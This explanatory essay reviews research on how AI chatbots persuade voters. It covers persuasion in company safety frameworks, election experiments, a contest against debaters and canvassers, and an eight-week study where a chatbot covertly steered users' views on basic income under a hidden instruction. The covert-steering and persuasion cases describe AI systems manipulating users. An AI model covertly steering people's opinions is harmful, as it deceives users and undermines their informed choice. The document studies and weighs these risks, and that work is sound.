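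*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, collected reactions to OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake because language models are growing more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said it ignored context, such as the danger to children or to people in authoritarian states. But a safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI thought it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical attack.

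Mowshowitz objects that persuasion could be irreversible, because the people it worked on would no longer want to reverse it. They might even be persuaded that the model wasn't dangerous. This is a good reason to keep measuring persuasion as models improve, and he thinks OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion as a subject of research. But his objection concerns a far more powerful system than any that researchers have tested, and most of the effects measured so far have faded within months.

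Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's policies in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU Code and a California law, lists it among four risks and mentions election interference. The framework describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for the other three risks, but for manipulation it refers to "this risk tier" without describing one. OpenAI prefers to monitor how people use its models after release. The lack of defined tiers for manipulation seems inconsistent with the Code, which expects companies to define measurable tiers for all four risks.

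Monitoring makes sense because an influence operation may be visible in the activity of a thousand linked accounts but not in any test of the model. But it is a poor check on a company that steers its own users, because the company would be monitoring itself. Thresholds also make it more likely that someone will act on a test result. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A finding about persuasion could not trigger the same procedure.

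Anthropic signed the EU Code too. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it made no commitments on persuasion because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

None of these policies specifies an effect size in votes or percentage points, but researchers have measured such effects. Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election and asked how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

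*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In studies before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

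Lin and colleagues found the largest shift among some 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Familiarity probably explains much of the difference, since most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, while few people in Massachusetts had strong views on psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

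A shift of a few points on a scale doesn't necessarily change a vote, since a Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 out of 100 still votes for Trump. Changes in voting intention are a more useful measure, though people may not vote as they intend. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, said that about one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported such a change (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that about a third of the effect remained a month later, and that nobody knows how it would hold up in a real campaign, where people can ignore the chatbot and hear from the other side.

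The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI can change what people do as well as what they report. But signing a petition at the end of a chat takes a few seconds, whereas a voter may have weeks to reconsider.

### Debate champions and canvassers

AI might change opinions simply because any long conversation does. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare for about eight hours. They also hired 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

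Compared with a non-political chat, members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 percentage points, the canvassers by 6.9 and the debaters by 8.3. AI shifted them by about 14 points in the contests with the public and the debaters. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. No individual human persuader did better than AI. The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

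In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers recontacted their participants in September 2026. Among those who answered, AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months after the original conversation, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

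AI therefore beats skilled people at this task, but in most elections a campaign's alternative to a chatbot is more likely to be a video than a world champion debater typing to one voter at a time. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), 5,267 people either talked to a chatbot about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage, watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or were in a comparison group. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisement. It ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have surpassed, so a chatbot might do better today. But an advertisement takes a minute or less, while the conversations about British policy typically lasted 14 minutes.

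### Eight weeks of covert steering

A company that wanted to influence an election with its own chatbot would probably try to hide the attempt. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well such hidden persuasion works. They built a general-purpose chatbot with features like those of ChatGPT and gave registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

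For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction. At the end, people in one of those two groups also each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

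The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert steering moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the open effect was 0.36 standard deviations and the covert effect was 0.034, just large enough to detect.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it comes up easily when people discuss jobs or money, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then showed all participants an economic news story and some suggested economic topics. Even so, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

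Exposure was not the only limit on covert persuasion. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with few openings, but their views didn't change more. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for open arguments.

The comparison makes covert steering look somewhat weaker than it was, because the researchers measured the open effect minutes after the conversation, but many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the time they measured the covert effect. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within the previous day, the covert effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open effect.

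Some users seem to have sensed the steering. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company would therefore risk losing customers. But participants used and trusted the steered chatbot about as much as the ordinary one during the study, so the risk may not deter an owner who cares more about politics than revenue.

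A determined company could also go further than Velez and colleagues, who relied on a cautious instruction, by training a model to persuade or giving it biased sources. But the experiment made steering easier than usual in other ways, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and few Americans hold firm views on basic income. Covertly changing Republicans' and Democrats' views of a presidential candidate would probably be much harder.

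### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns have so far spent heavily on a cruder use of AI. Nieman Lab (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, reports that sum for the US midterms in November and says it is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The ratio mostly reflects how little campaigns spent in 2024, which it implies was less than about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the ads.

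Many AI-made campaign ads probably influenced voters no differently from ordinary ones. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) describes uses of AI that range from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. An AI-generated picture of a factory does the same job as a photograph of one. The fabricated monologue is worse, because viewers may believe the candidate said those things. By 11 October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them didn't disclose that AI was used.

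Spending measures how much attention campaigns bought, not how many votes they changed. Experiments have found that conventional advertisements change how people rate candidates very little, about as little as the covert chatbot changed views of basic income. AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, so campaigns can make more of them and respond faster, but voters don't gain any more time to watch them.

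### The sceptics' case

Sceptics accept the experimental results but doubt that they apply to elections. Researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do unprompted. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Rand, whose experiments found some of the large effects, also says it is hard to get people to engage with a campaign's chatbot.

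People also resist sources they consider hostile. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting misconceptions about economics among people who had been led to see it as politically biased. A chatbot with a reputation for pushing one party would have the most trouble persuading the people it needed to win over. Finally, effects fade, so a campaign that persuades voters in the spring may change few votes in November.

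The argument gives strong reason to doubt that chatbots are already deciding elections, but it is weaker as a forecast. If Americans have 300 million conversations with an assistant in the week before an election, and 0.01% of them include a request for a voting recommendation, that is 30,000 requests. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be the most engaged and the hardest to move. That is plausible for someone who wants to argue about immigration, but not for someone who asks which of nine candidates for a judgeship to choose, because she has no opinion to defend. The assistant's answer may be the only advice she gets.

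The fading of effects also matters less in the final days of a campaign. If a voter changes her mind on Monday and votes on Tuesday, her vote counts even if she later regrets it.

### 6,000 votes in an election of two million

In a hypothetical election with two million voters, 10% of them, or 200,000, talk to a chatbot that promotes one candidate. Of these, 3% switch to that candidate from the rival, and half of the switchers stay switched until they vote. Each of those 3,000 votes is one more for the favoured candidate and one fewer for the rival, so the margin shifts by 6,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. Most elections aren't that close, but Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 points.

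The result is the product of the inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table varies one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who have the conversation | 0.1% to 20% | 60 to 12,000 votes |
| Share of those who switch | 1% to 10% | 2,000 to 20,000 votes |
| Share of switches that last until the vote | 14% to 100% | 1,680 to 12,000 votes |

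The upper figure for switching comes from the experiments in Canada and Poland. The lower figure for lasting switches is the share of AI's effect that survived five to ten months in the British experiments. The range for reach is a guess, because nobody knows how many voters have such conversations. Its ends differ 200-fold, compared with tenfold and about sevenfold for the other two ranges. Reach is therefore the most important input to measure, but experiments that pay everyone to take part can't do so.

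The example also assumes that every chatbot promotes the same candidate. If rival campaigns use equally good chatbots, much of the effect cancels out. If 60% of the 3,000 lasting switches go to one candidate and 40% to the other, the margin shifts by only 1,200 votes, and with an even split it doesn't shift. This is one reason to worry more about the companies that supply the models than about the campaigns that use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to them.

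A weak influence on many people can change more votes than a strong influence on a few. Suppose 1% of the two million voters, or 20,000 people, talk to a campaign's openly persuasive chatbot just before voting on a basic income, and it moves their support by 21 points. That changes 4,200 votes and shifts the margin by 8,400. Now suppose 40% of voters, or 800,000 people, use an assistant whose owner covertly steers them, and their support moves by one point. That changes 8,000 votes and shifts the margin by 16,000.

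The second calculation relies on an estimate that could really be zero and on data from people who were paid to use the chatbot heavily. It still shows why a 1-point effect isn't automatically reassuring. Velez and colleagues say that effects of this size could matter in a close election. They also suggest that outsiders can detect covert steering, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes, by regularly asking the same questions and checking whether the answers have become more political.

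### A swing won by accurate argument

Suppose everything the chatbot told those 200,000 voters was true, including that one candidate had closed two hospitals, and 3,000 people who hadn't known about the closures changed their votes after learning of them. It is hard to see the harm in this. Campaigns are supposed to give voters reasons, and if nobody could be persuaded, an election would only measure existing loyalties. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted by Scientific American, finds it encouraging that people respond to facts even when those facts contradict what they believed.

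Accuracy in a single conversation isn't enough. The chatbot may have left out that the candidate opened three larger hospitals, and a voter who hears from only one side can't easily notice the omission. Chatbots also made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied. A left-leaning voter might therefore be misled more often than a right-leaning one, even if both campaigns used the same model with the same instructions to be truthful.

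AI persuasion should be compared with the persuasion voters would otherwise have met. Much political advertising is selective or false, so a chatbot that gets four claims in five right could leave people better informed than the advertisements it replaces. It could also help a small charity or a poor candidate compete with rivals who can afford professional canvassers. But if only the richer side can use the best model, its arguments, even if true, could win only because voters never hear the equally good reply.

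Researchers could test for this by letting voters talk to a second, equally capable chatbot arguing for the other candidate. If most of the 3,000 stay switched after hearing both, the first chatbot probably gave them reasons they accept. If most switch back, the swing depended on which side got to speak to them. No developer's threshold makes this distinction. On a test of persuasive power, a model that moved opinion by 21 points through honest, open argument would look more dangerous than one that moved it by one point while following its owner's secret instructions. But voters in the first case know that someone is trying to persuade them and can look for the other side of the argument, while voters in the second don't know there is anything to look for.
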